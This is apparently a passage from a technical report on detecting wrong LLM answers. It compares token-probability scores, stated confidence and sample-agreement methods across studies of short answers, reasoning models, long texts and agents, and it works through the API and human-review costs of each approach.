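When Hobelsberger and colleagues kept only answers with a CoCoA confidence above 0.8, accuracy rose from 61% to 87% on trivia, with 53% of the answers left, and from 68% to 89% on math, with 39% left. They do not report these figures for the token score alone, which might have done as well with a tenth of the computation for generation.

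CoCoA looks more useful for a team that already pays for ten samples and wants to know whether token probabilities would add anything. In Pawar and colleagues' tests of GPT-5.4, CoCoA had a higher AUROC than graded similarity on five of the seven datasets, by 0.01 to 0.11. Its AUROC was slightly lower on the checks and 0.056 lower on the financial summaries. CoCoA needs only the log-probabilities of the tokens in the answer, so GPT-5.4's lack of alternative tokens doesn't affect it.

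With a few hundred graded answers, a team can instead train a detector that combines several signals. Pawar and colleagues trained a logistic regression on semantic and token features, and its best version was within 0.05 AUROC of the leading method in 20 of 26 comparisons. Bouchard and Chauhan took a weighted average of all their scores and tuned the weights. Compared with the best single score, this raised F1 from 0.58 to 0.62 on GSM8K but lowered it from 0.53 to 0.49 on PopQA.

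### Why the results conflict

Differences in the type of answer explain much of the disagreement between these comparisons. Token scores do well when one or a few tokens decide whether the answer is right, as with a name, a date or an argument in a tool call. On the math and science problems in OpenHalDet, the models wrote out their working, so perplexity averaged over many tokens outside the final answer. Hobelsberger and colleagues asked for only a short final answer to the same kind of school math question, and their token score reached 0.838. They reported no agreement score for those questions, so agreement might have done equally well.

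The choice of token score matters about as much as whether to use one. In OpenHalDet's math tests, perplexity trailed the best text-only score by 0.03 to 0.10, but P(True) trailed it by at most 0.011 for three models and led by 0.07 for the fourth. Bouchard and Chauhan found that the minimum token probability was among the best scores on web searches and among the worst on GSM8K. Studies can make token probabilities look less useful than they are by scoring the whole reply, as the comparison of 80 models did, or by reading the probabilities after a different prompt, as Kim and Kang showed.

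Agreement scores vary just as much with their settings. Li and colleagues used five samples, Gabriel and Wang ten, and Bouchard and Chauhan 15, which may partly explain why agreement did best in the last of these studies. But the number of samples is probably not the main reason, because Pawar and colleagues tried between 3 and 20 samples and found that more did not consistently help. In their study, temperature had opposite effects on different datasets. Their trained classifier did best at a temperature of 0.5 on ambiguous questions and at 1.2 on questions that combine several facts.

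These studies differ too much for an average gap to be meaningful, so the table lists some of the measured gaps separately. A positive number means the token score did better. All results are AUROC except the two for Gemini.

| Setting | Token score | Text-only score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions, three 7–8B models (Gabriel and Wang) | First-token confidence, 0.820 | Agreement of ten samples, 0.793 | +0.027 |
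| Same questions and models | First-token confidence, 0.820 | Stated confidence, 0.700 | +0.120 |
| Trivia, Llama 3.2 3B (Hobelsberger and colleagues) | Sequence likelihood, 0.841 | Agreement of five samples, 0.793 | +0.048, on different answers |
| Question answering, Llama 3.1 8B (Li and colleagues) | Perplexity, 0.760 | Best of four scores, 0.737 | +0.023 |
| Science problems, Llama 3.1 8B (Li and colleagues) | Perplexity, 0.645 | Best of four scores, 0.739 | −0.094 |
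| Web searches, Gemini 1.0 Pro (Bouchard and Chauhan) | Better of two scores, F1 0.56 | Best of six scores with 15 samples, F1 0.57 | −0.01 |
| School math, Gemini 1.0 Pro (Bouchard and Chauhan) | Better of two scores, F1 0.51 | Best of six scores with 15 samples, F1 0.58 | −0.07 |
| Finance and law questions, GPT-5.4 (Pawar and colleagues) | Variance of log-probabilities over ten samples, 0.721 | Graded similarity of the same samples, 0.538 | +0.183 |
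| Summaries of financial texts, GPT-5.4 (Pawar and colleagues) | Variance of log-probabilities over ten samples, 0.560 | Graded similarity of the same samples, 0.750 | −0.190 |

Doing without token probabilities usually loses more accuracy when a team can generate only one answer per question than when it can sample several, because the alternative is then the model's stated confidence. Averaged over OpenHalDet's 17 datasets, perplexity beat stated confidence by 0.05 to 0.09 for each of the four models. In Hobelsberger and colleagues' tests, sequence likelihood's lead over stated confidence ranged from 0.03 on yes-or-no questions to 0.29 on math.

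This gap may shrink as models improve. Li and colleagues also tested Llama 3.3 70B on seven of the datasets. Perplexity averaged 0.718 and stated confidence averaged 0.707, though stated confidence scored higher on five of the seven. For Llama 3.1 8B, the averages on the same datasets were 0.739 and 0.685. This comparison covers only one pair of models, and none of the five studies compares stated confidence with token probabilities on a current commercial model.

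## Reasoning models, long texts and agents

Most comparisons of confidence scores use short answers, so there is less evidence about long reasoning, long reports and tasks with many steps, which customers also ask commercial models to do. On math problems, token scores and stated confidence ranked worked solutions about equally well on average, so customers without token probabilities may be at little disadvantage there. The disadvantage is clearer when they sample many long chains of reasoning, because methods that reduce the computation this takes use the probabilities while the model is still writing.

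### What the final answer's probability measures after reasoning

Long reasoning affects the final answer's probability the same way an explanation written before a label affects the label's. If a model's working ends with "so the total is 42", the "42" in the final answer will have a probability close to 1, even if the working contains a mistake.

The uncertainty is now in the working. Suppose 70% of the chains of working that the model might write lead to 42 and 30% lead to 36, and the model then repeats its conclusion with a probability of 0.99. The probability of an answer to the question is a sum over every possible working:

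P(answer | question) = Σ P(working | question) × P(answer | question, working)

The probability that the model answers 42, summed over all the workings it could write, is about 0.70. The token probability of 42 in a single reply is 0.99 because it is conditioned on the working already written in that reply. Sampling several complete replies and counting how often they answer 42 estimates the 0.70, and this requires only the text of the replies.

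Research on ending the reasoning early supports this account. In *TERMINATOR* (2026), token confidence spiked where the final answer first appeared in the working. *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (2025) describes how models tend to continue with words such as "wait" when they could stop. The informative probabilities are therefore in the working, but providers of closed reasoning models usually hide both the working and its probabilities.

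### Token scores and stated confidence on math problems

*Probability Is Not Enough* (Li, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) compared token scores with stated confidence on worked math solutions. It tested eight open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on four sets of problems, three of them from contests. The token scores covered the whole solution. For the stated confidence, the model rated its answer from 0 to 10 in reply to a follow-up message.

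The three basic token scores had average AUROCs of 0.727 to 0.738, and stated confidence had 0.735. These averages are close, but the results differ widely between model families. The table shows averages calculated from the published results, and its last column shows a new score based on *divergent tokens*.

| Models | Length-normalized likelihood | Stated confidence | Divergent tokens and average probability |
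|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (three models) | 0.721 | 0.753 | 0.794 |
| Qwen3 (three models) | 0.750 | 0.643 | 0.800 |
| Gemma 3 (two models) | 0.744 | 0.844 | 0.838 |
| All eight | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.808 |

Without token probabilities, a user of Qwen3 would lose about 0.11, while a user of Gemma 3 would do better with stated confidence anyway.

A divergent token is one where two models disagree strongly about what should come next. Both models read the same finished solution, and a program compares their probabilities, P and Q, at each position with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

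divergence = H((P + Q) / 2) − ½ H(P) − ½ H(Q)

H is the entropy. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is 0 when the two models agree exactly and 1 when they have no likely token in common. If one model assigns a probability of 0.9 to "+" and 0.1 to "−", and the other assigns the reverse, the divergence is 0.53. This is just above the threshold of 0.50 for Qwen2.5, so the token counts as divergent.

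Solutions with more divergent tokens were correct less often. For Qwen2.5 7B on one set, accuracy fell from 97–99% with no divergent tokens to 24–29% with 11 or more. Longer solutions contain more divergent tokens, but length doesn't explain the whole effect. When Li, Liu and colleagues divided the count by the solution's length, accuracy still fell from 97–99% in the tenth of solutions with the lowest ratios to 45–54% in the tenth with the highest.

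The score in the table combines the number of divergent tokens, m, with the average token probability of the solution, C:

confidence = C^(m + 4)

If C is 0.95, three divergent tokens give a confidence of 0.70 and ten give 0.49. A simpler version leaves out C and subtracts 0.09 from 0.95 for each divergent token, down to a minimum of 0.05. It had an AUROC of 0.753, so the count alone did slightly better than the basic token scores.

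Two outside models can also do the counting, so the method works when the main model returns only text. Li, Liu and colleagues had two small Qwen2.5 models read DeepSeek-V3.2's solutions to problems from four contests. Here stated confidence ranked the solutions better, with an average AUROC of 0.837 against 0.731 for the score that uses both the count and the probabilities. But stated confidence had a worse expected calibration error (ECE), 0.402 against 0.137 for the simple count. Replacing C in the formula with the stated confidence improved on both figures, with an ECE of 0.067 and an AUROC of 0.839.

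These calibration results are hard to apply in practice because the test used equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. A model that is right 90% of the time and always states 0.95 is off by 0.05 in normal use but would be off by 0.45 in such a test. A team with graded answers can recalibrate the stated confidence. The counting method also needs the model's full reasoning, which customers of closed reasoning models usually don't get.

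Asking a model for its confidence can also make its answers worse. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 57.5% of the contest problems with an ordinary prompt, 51.5% when it had to state a confidence in the same reply, and 44.9% when it had to give two candidate answers with probabilities. For two smaller Qwen3 models, asking for a single confidence changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. A team can avoid the risk by asking in a follow-up message, when the answer is already fixed.

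The most accurate detector on the first four sets was a *process reward model*, a separate model trained to grade each step of a solution. It uses only text and had an average AUROC of 0.904. On DeepSeek's solutions, it averaged 0.760 and scored 0.604 on one contest, so its advantage may not extend to stronger models or harder problems.

The eight models in this study had a limit of 8,192 tokens, so their solutions were short for reasoning models. This is probably why Qwen3-32B solved only 28% of the problems from a 2024 contest, compared with 81% in *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Li, Liu and colleagues did not test any agreement score.

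### Stated confidence and agreement with only two samples

Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, 2026) tested agreement between repeated answers on much longer reasoning, with up to 60,000 tokens per reply. They used three open reasoning models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B) on 17 tasks in mathematics, science and related subjects, and the humanities. Each model answered every question ten times and stated its confidence each time.

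The combined score gives equal weight to the two signals:

combined score = ½ × share of replies with the most common answer + ½ × average confidence stated in those replies

Suppose two replies have stated confidences of 0.9 and 0.8. If their answers agree, the score is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.85 = 0.925. If they disagree, one answer is picked at random. If it is the one with a stated confidence of 0.9, the score is ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.9 = 0.70.

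The table shows average AUROC over the three models and the tasks in each group.

| Tasks | Stated confidence, one reply | Stated confidence, eight replies | Agreement, eight replies | Combined, two replies | Combined, eight replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (3) | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Science and related subjects (8) | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities (6) | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

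The combined score from two replies outperformed either signal alone from eight replies in every group, probably because each signal makes up for a weakness in the other. With two replies, agreement can only be complete or absent, so many questions tie, and the stated confidence breaks those ties. The second reply exposes some answers that the model stated confidently but did not repeat.

The second reply appears to help most in mathematics, where it raised AUROC by 0.129, compared with 0.064 in each of the other groups. But much of this difference comes from one task with only 60 contest problems, where AUROC rose from 0.664 to 0.895. The average gain was 0.079 on the other two mathematics tasks, which have over 1,300 questions each. Law was the weakest subject, with an AUROC of 0.574 for one stated confidence and 0.681 for eight combined replies.

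Agreement between samples was less useful on its own than results from ordinary models would suggest. Del and colleagues compared long and short reasoning in gpt-oss-20b with matched token budgets and found that agreement was a clearly weaker signal with long reasoning. They suggest that in a single long reply, the model may already consider and reject alternatives that would otherwise appear only in separate samples.

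They did not test token scores, so the study can't show what token probabilities would have added. The combined score reached 0.842 in mathematics, well above the 0.738 that Li, Liu and colleagues found for length-normalized likelihood, but the models, problems and length of working all differ.

### Ending weak reasoning early

Sampling can also improve the answer itself. In *majority voting*, the model answers the same question many times and the most common answer is chosen. For Qwen3-8B, using 512 replies instead of one raised accuracy on a 2025 math contest from 68% to 82%, but this took 100 million extra tokens. Fu and colleagues used token probabilities to make such votes more accurate while generating less text.

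Their *token confidence* is the average negative log-probability of the k most likely tokens at a position:

token confidence = −(ln P₁ + ln P₂ + … + ln Pₖ) / k

Unlike perplexity, this score is higher when the model is more certain, because the alternatives then have very low probabilities. With k = 2, probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01 give a score of 2.31, while 0.50 and 0.50 give 0.69.

An average over the whole working can hide a short passage where the reasoning broke down. Fu and colleagues therefore average over a moving window of 2,048 tokens and use the lowest value. Their method, DeepConf, works as follows:

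1. Generate 16 complete replies and record the lowest window in each.
2. Set a threshold that would keep, for example, the most confident 10% of those replies.
3. Generate more replies, and stop each one as soon as a window falls below the threshold.
4. Let the finished replies vote, with more weight for confident ones, and stop when one answer has a large enough share of the vote or the budget runs out.

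This reduced the number of generated tokens by up to 84.7% compared with finishing every reply, with equal or better accuracy.

In a separate test, all 512 replies were complete, and only the 10% whose last 2,048 tokens had the highest confidence were counted in the vote. Across 14 combinations of model and question set, this changed accuracy by an average of 2.3 percentage points compared with ordinary voting. The changes ranged from a loss of 4.0 points to a gain of 14.3, and some of the question sets have only 30 problems. Merely weighting each vote by the average confidence of the whole reply made almost no difference.

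Customers of closed models can't reproduce these savings from text alone. DeepConf needs the probabilities of several alternatives for every token of the reasoning while the model is writing it. A customer who sees only final answers can still stop sampling once enough of them agree, but pays in full for each reply sampled.

The same is true of methods that shorten a single reply. *Think Just Enough* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) stops the reasoning when token entropy indicates enough confidence, which reduced computation by 25% to 50% without lowering accuracy. The signal was present in recent reasoning models but not in Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary chat model.

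### Finding the error in a long text

One score for a whole biography or report is of limited use because a reviewer still has to find the mistake. A detector can instead score each sentence, each claim or each *entity*, a short unit such as a name, a date or a phrase. In a biography by ChatGPT, the sentence "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia" gave the right date but the wrong place. A single score for that sentence would not have separated the correct claim from the wrong one.

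SelfCheckGPT (Manakul et al., 2023) was an influential early method for checking individual sentences. It samples more versions of the whole text and compares each sentence of the original with them, for example by scoring how little they contradict it on average. The method needs only text, not token probabilities, but it can't identify which word in a sentence is wrong.

Token probabilities should have an advantage here, since every word has its own. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *HalluEntity*, tested this on 157 biographies by ChatGPT, which they divided into 18,785 entities. About 15% of the entities were wrong. They had 17 open-weight models read the biographies and computed five scores from each model's token probabilities. The scores were likelihood, entropy, SAR (which gives more weight to tokens that matter to the meaning) and two others:

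- *Claim-conditioned probability* compares the chosen token only with alternatives that would confirm or contradict it. If "Leeds" has 0.5, "York" 0.2 and "the" 0.3, it ignores "the" and gives "Leeds" 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.71.
- *Focus* scores only key words such as names and numbers. It also raises the uncertainty of a word if the model paid attention to earlier uncertain words when reading it.

The table shows the preprint's results for Llama 3 8B, from *HalluEntity*. The last two columns use the threshold with the best F1.

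| Score | AUROC | Flagged entities that were wrong | Wrong entities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.57 | 18% | 74% |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 17% | 86% |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.57 | 15% | 100% |
| SAR | 0.67 | 26% | 51% |
| Focus | 0.78 | 38% | 66% |

The plain token scores flag far too many correct entities. In a set of 1,000 entities with 150 errors, likelihood would flag about 620 entities and catch 111 of the errors, which is barely better than flagging at random. Focus would flag about 260 and catch 99. Focus did best for every model family, and using a larger model usually improved a score by less than 0.01. All five scores did poorly on biographies with few errors, where F1 was about 0.2.

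Models tend to be least confident in the first few words of a sentence, where many continuations are possible. But only 9% of the first six words were wrong, compared with 36% of the last six. Plain token scores therefore raise false alarms at the start of a sentence and miss errors at the end.

Focus avoids many false alarms by ignoring words such as "is" and "to", which are rarely wrong. This supports scoring only the key words, but that won't eliminate false alarms, because Focus still flagged many correct names.

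Customers of a closed model can also use Focus, with an open-weight model as a surrogate. Yeh and colleagues used a surrogate for ChatGPT's biographies, so their results don't show how well ChatGPT's own token probabilities would have worked.

Asking a strong model to find the errors may work as well as the best token score. In *Enoki* (2026), GPT-5.2 had an AUROC of 0.776 on the same benchmark, about the same as Focus with Llama 3 8B. But the prompt given to GPT-5.2 comes from a benchmark on answers based on retrieved documents, so the model may have had a source text to check against.

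Yeh and colleagues did not test agreement scores, because these are calculated for a whole text rather than for each entity. A team can still score individual claims by turning each into a question, such as "Where was he born?", sampling several answers and checking whether they agree.

Users who run the model themselves can use its activations to locate errors in programs. In *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Klassert (2026) trained small classifiers that reached an AUROC of 0.90 for whole programs in the best setting. In programs known to be wrong, a faulty line was among the three highest-ranked lines up to 81% of the time. Klassert did not compare these classifiers with token scores or agreement scores, so the result doesn't show how much API customers lose by not having access to activations.

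### Why step confidence doesn't add up for agents

An agent may search a database, edit several files and run a program before it finishes. Multiplying its confidence in each step gives the right confidence for the whole task only if the steps succeed or fail independently.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, use a coin flip to show that multiplying an agent's confidence in each step can give the wrong probability that the whole task succeeds. In their example, a task has two steps that each succeed half the time. The agent states a confidence of 0.5 for each, which is perfectly calibrated, and the product is 0.25. But if both steps depend on the same coin flip, the task succeeds half the time when both need heads, and never when one needs heads and the other needs tails.

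For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ, the chance that both succeed is:

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two steps each succeed 90% of the time, multiplying their success rates gives an 81% chance that both succeed, but if their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, the true chance is 85.5%. The gap can grow over a long task. Lin and colleagues measured it in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent has up to 50 steps to complete a chore. For Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave a 49% chance of completing them without a mistake, but 62% of runs actually did so.

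Using stated confidence adds another error, because slight overconfidence compounds across steps. If an agent states 0.95 for each of four steps and each actually succeeds 80% of the time, the stated values multiply to 0.81, but the true chance that all four succeed is 0.41 if the steps are independent. Lin and colleagues saw errors of this size in chains of four questions. The ECE was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for the whole chain. In the one condition where errors were measurably correlated, overconfidence mattered about ten times as much as the correlation.

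Agents can also repair mistakes, so a failed step does not always mean a failed task. A more direct approach is to ask the agent at every step how likely it is to complete the whole task. Lin and colleagues compared this stated probability with a baseline, fitted to the outcomes of other runs, that predicted success from the step number alone. The tests covered 300 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts, and 416 or 512 runs of ALFWorld for each model.

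| Task and model | AUROC: stated probability | AUROC: product of step confidences | AUROC: step number | ECE: stated probability | ECE: step number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.591 | 0.630 | 0.562 | 0.125 | 0.046 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.533 | 0.732 | 0.755 | 0.209 | 0.021 |
| ALFWorld, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.293 | 0.662 | 0.768 | 0.650 | 0.009 |

The agent's stated probability did not consistently beat the step number. On HotpotQA, its small lead in AUROC could be due to chance. In ALFWorld, the step number was clearly better for both models, and Llama's stated probability tended to be higher in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded. On the HotpotQA questions, the stated probability of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer commercial model, ranked runs clearly better than the step number, which was no better than chance. However, Gemini's stated probability had an ECE of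 0.248.

The step number has an advantage in ALFWorld because successful runs tend to end early, so most runs that reach step 40 will fail. Stated confidence might still help to distinguish two runs at the same step, but these AUROCs don't measure that separately because they combine moments from different steps.

The models became more overconfident as the run went on in all four combinations of task and model. With Qwen2.5-32B, the stated probability was 0.17 too low at the first step and 0.32 too high at the sixth. Averaging over all steps hides much of this change. A team that monitors agents should check calibration separately for early and late steps, and include the step number in its own detector.

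Waiting for the agent to express doubt is risky. In the ALFWorld runs that contained a mistake, the first mistake came on average 35% of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and 20% for Llama 3.1 8B. Stated confidence in that step was about 0.85 for both models, and no more than 10% of those runs succeeded.

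## What the substitutes cost

A user without token probabilities pays for extra calls to the model and for the extra time people spend reviewing flagged answers. When answers are short, reviewing usually costs far more than the calls. With reasoning models, sampling ten more answers to every question can cost more than the review time it saves.

### The cost of one question

Providers charge separately for input and output tokens, so the model cost of answering and scoring one question is:

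cost = N × (I × a + O × b) / 1,000,000 + G

N is the number of answers, I the input tokens, and O the output tokens per answer, including any reasoning. The prices per million tokens are a for input and b for output. G is the cost of any other model that groups or judges the answers. If the provider charges for the input only once, I × a is added once instead of being multiplied by N.

Suppose input costs $2 per million tokens and output costs $10. A 500-token question with a 50-token answer then costs $0.0010 + $0.0005 = $0.0015. The last column below is calculated for 5,000 output tokens, including both the reasoning and the answer.

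| Score | What the user pays for | Short answer | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token score | One answer | $0.0015 | $0.051 |
| Stated confidence, same reply | About 20 more input tokens and 5 more output tokens | $0.0016 | $0.051 |
| Stated confidence, follow-up message | A second call that repeats the question and answer | $0.0027 | $0.052 |
| Agreement of ten samples with the main answer | Eleven answers | $0.0165 | $0.561 |
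| The same, with input charged once | Eleven outputs and one input | $0.0065 | $0.551 |

The follow-up message nearly doubles the cost of a short answer because the provider charges for the original question again. This applies even when the provider stores the conversation. OpenAI, for example, bills all the earlier input in a chain of responses as new input. P(True) costs about the same as a follow-up message. The reasoning column assumes that the model doesn't reason again before stating its confidence.

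Grouping is free when the answers are labels or numbers, because a program can compare them directly. A small NLI model on the team's own machine adds no charge per token. If the team pays a language model to compare sentences, sorting the ten answers into groups of 7, 2 and 1 takes 11 to 23 comparisons. With 200 input tokens and a one-token verdict, each comparison costs about $0.0004, so grouping adds $0.005 to $0.009 per question. A model at a twentieth of the price would reduce that to less than $0.0005.

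### Current list prices

The three largest providers of closed models currently charge five times as much for output as for input on their main models, so the costs above scale in proportion to their prices. The table shows the cost of 10,000 questions at the standard prices listed in OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Anthropic's *Pricing* and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*.

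| Models | Input / output price | Short: one answer | Short: eleven | Reasoning: one answer | Reasoning: eleven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.75 | $8.25 | $26 | $281 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $1.50 / $7.50 | $11 | $124 | $383 | $4,208 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $15 | $165 | $510 | $5,610 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3 / $15 | $23 | $248 | $765 | $8,415 |
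| Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon | $4 / $20 | $30 | $330 | $1,020 | $11,220 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $60 | $660 | $2,040 | $22,440 |

The prices of Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon doubled on December 1, when a promotion ended. A team that samples eleven answers pays the higher price for each one.

The costs in the short-answer columns are too low for models that always reason. Google Cloud's *Generate content with the Gemini API* lists no reasoning level below "low" for Gemini 4. At $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, 500 tokens of reasoning would raise the cost of a short answer from $0.0015 to $0.0065.

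### Discounts for repeated questions

Samples of the same question share the same input, and all three providers offer some way to pay less for it.

| Provider | Several answers per request | Later reads of cached input, as a share of the input price | Batch discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Only in the older Chat Completions API | 5% for GPT-6.2 | 50% |
| Google | Preview feature, input charged once | 5% for Gemini 4 | 50% |
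| Anthropic | Not in its OpenAI-compatible interface | 2.5% for Fable 5.2, 5% for Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, 10% for Haiku 5.5 | 50% |

Google's feature doesn't work with streaming, where the reply appears as the model writes it, and a team should check that its model accepts the setting. In the forum thread *N parameter for gpt5.1 producing n identical outputs?*, a user tested OpenAI's setting, n, on GPT-5.1 and got different answers, as sampling requires. But OpenAI recommends its newer Responses API for all new projects, and that API returns only one answer per request.

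Caching saves the most when the prompt is long. Suppose a question comes with a 20,000-token contract and the answer has 50 tokens. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, one answer costs $0.0405 and eleven separate answers cost $0.4455. With caching, input costs 25% more than the normal price for the first request, but the contract costs only 5% of the normal price for each of the other ten. The eleven answers then cost $0.0755, less than twice the price of one.

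A 500-token question may be too short to cache. *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026*, a guide by the software vendor eesel AI, lists a minimum of 512 tokens for Claude Opus 5 and 1,024 for an earlier model. The first request also has to store the prompt before the others can read it, so sending all eleven at once may lose the discount.

Batch discounts suit a team that checks answers overnight, but not one that checks them while a customer waits. OpenAI has an intermediate option for GPT-6.2, which makes background requests 30% cheaper if they can take up to two hours and 40% cheaper if they can take up to eight. Anthropic's batch and caching discounts can be combined.

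### Waiting time

Sampling raises the price much more than the waiting time, because a program can send all the requests at once. The user then waits for the slowest reply. If one reply in ten takes more than 20 seconds, the chance that at least one of eleven does is 1 − 0.9¹¹, or 69%. A program can set a deadline and score only the answers that arrive in time, but the missing ones may be those that needed the most reasoning. The team should therefore apply the same deadline when it builds its test.

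Parallel requests also use up the provider's rate limits faster. A team that is close to its limit will have to wait or ask for a higher one.

Grouping starts only after the answers arrive. Comparing each answer with the groups found so far must run partly in sequence. Comparing every pair takes more computation, but the comparisons can run in parallel. Asking the model to state its confidence in the same reply adds almost no delay, while asking in a follow-up message adds one more round trip.

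A team can also pay for speed. Anthropic's fast mode generates output up to 2.5 times faster on Opus 5.5, at double the price.

### Stopping once the answers agree

Most questions don't need eleven answers. A simple rule is to generate three, stop if they agree, and generate eight more if they don't. If the model's most likely answer has probability p and its other answers are each too rare to come up three times, the rule stops early with probability p³.

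| Probability of the favourite answer | Chance of stopping after three | Average number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 97% | 3.2 |
| 0.95 | 86% | 4.1 |
| 0.80 | 51% | 6.9 |
| 0.50 | 13% | 10.0 |

If four-fifths of the questions are like the second row and the rest are like the last, the questions average 5.3 answers each. With reasoning, this lowers the cost per question from $0.561 to $0.271.

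Taking fewer samples lets some errors go undetected. When the model's most likely answer is wrong and has a probability of 0.80, three samples all give that answer 51% of the time, but eleven do so only 9% of the time. Doubtful questions also take two rounds of sampling instead of one. These figures are calculated, not measured, so a team should test the rule on its own graded answers before relying on it.

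Experiments with fixed numbers of samples also suggest stopping after a few. *Verify when Uncertain*, by Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), cites earlier work in which the benefit of more samples leveled off at three to five. For reasoning models, two replies combined with stated confidence already do well. When Del and colleagues tested this combined score on science tasks, its AUROC rose from 0.802 with two replies to 0.815 with five and 0.820 with eight.

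At the illustrative prices, going from two reasoning replies to five adds $1,530 per 10,000 questions. If a fifth of the answers are wrong and the team reviews a fifth of all answers, it finds roughly 20 to 30 more errors per 10,000 answers for each 0.01 increase in AUROC. With the three extra replies, it would find about 25 to 40 more errors, at $40 to $60 each. In mathematics, where going from two replies to five raised AUROC from 0.842 to 0.868, each additional error costs about half as much. Adding three more replies after the first five would cost $100 to $150 per additional error.

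### Calling a second model only for doubtful cases

A team can sample from a second model instead of drawing more samples from the first. To test how much information the main model's own samples contain, Xue and colleagues trained a neural network on graded answers to predict errors from the similarities between every pair of samples. The best existing agreement scores performed almost as well as the network, so a better way of comparing the same samples would gain little. Adding answers from a second model made better error detection possible, sometimes even when the second model was weaker.

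To limit the cost, they call the second model only when agreement is neither high nor low:

1. Sample ten answers from the main model and compute their average disagreement.
2. Accept the main answer if the disagreement is below a low threshold, and flag it if the disagreement is above a high one.
3. In between, sample ten answers from the second model and compare them with the main model's ten. Flag the main answer if the average disagreement between the two sets exceeds a third threshold.

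The table shows results averaged over the main models, with Llama 3 70B as the second model. The middle columns give the share of questions that had to go to the second model to keep part of the gain in AUROC.

| Questions | Largest gain in AUROC | To keep 70% of it | To keep 90% | To keep 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (SQuAD) | 0.10 | 48.5% | 83.0% | 86.5% |
| Trivia | 0.10 | 43.0% | 70.5% | 78.5% |
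| Web searches | 0.07 | 39.5% | 65.0% | 72.0% |

A gain of 0.07 to 0.10 is large compared with most differences between agreement scores. But to keep 95% of it, a team can skip only 13.5% to 28% of the calls to the second model, and it still pays for ten samples from the main model on every question. At the illustrative prices for both models, the total cost of a short trivia question falls by 10%, from $0.0315 to $0.0283. Keeping only 70% of the gain would lower it to $0.0230.

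Choosing a cheap second model may save more. Ten short answers from Claude Haiku 5.5 cost $0.00075, a twentieth of the $0.015 for ten from Claude Sonnet 5.5, so there is little need to limit their number to save money. The team would need to test whether Haiku catches Sonnet's errors. When the second model was weaker, Xue and colleagues got the best results with an intermediate number of calls, and consulting it on every question made detection worse.

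The thresholds, set on 400 labelled questions, worked nearly as well on different questions from the same dataset. All five models were open-weight and from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 era, so the size of the gain may differ for current models.

The same idea works with a cheaper first stage. A team could spend about $16 asking the model to state its confidence on all 10,000 short questions, then $45 sampling ten more answers to each of the 3,000 questions with the lowest stated confidence. This would total $61, compared with $165 for sampling everything, but errors that the model stated with high confidence would never reach the second stage.

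### Turning lost accuracy into review work

A less accurate score makes people read more correct answers to find the same errors. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 answers are wrong and the team wants to catch 800 of them:

reviews = errors caught + false-alarm rate × correct answers

At a false-alarm rate of 20%, the number of reviews is 800 + 0.20 × 9,000 = 2,600. At 30%, it is 3,500. If a review takes two minutes, the 900 additional reviews take 30 hours.

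The same calculation can convert the AUROCs that Gabriel and Wang measured on short factual questions into dollar amounts. The table assumes that the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width and that a review costs $1 (two minutes at $30 an hour). The model costs use the illustrative prices for short answers.

| Score | AUROC | Reviews to catch 800 errors | Model cost | Total |
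|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token confidence | 0.820 | 3,700 | $15 | about $3,700 |
| Agreement, ten samples | 0.793 | 4,200 | $165 | about $4,400 |
| Stated confidence | 0.700 | 5,700 | $16 | about $5,700 |

On these figures, losing token probabilities costs this team about $650 per 10,000 answers if it samples and about $2,000 if it relies on stated confidence. Sampling multiplies the model cost by eleven, but that adds only $150 here and saves about 1,500 reviews compared with stated confidence.

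This result reverses when the model reasons before answering. Ten more reasoning replies per question add $5,100, so avoiding 1,500 reviews saves money only if each review costs more than $3.40. A lawyer's review might cost that much, but a quick look at a product label would not. This assumes that reasoning does not change the AUROCs, which Gabriel and Wang did not test. For many teams with reasoning models, one or two replies with stated confidence will be the sensible limit.

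### The cost of keeping or replacing token probabilities

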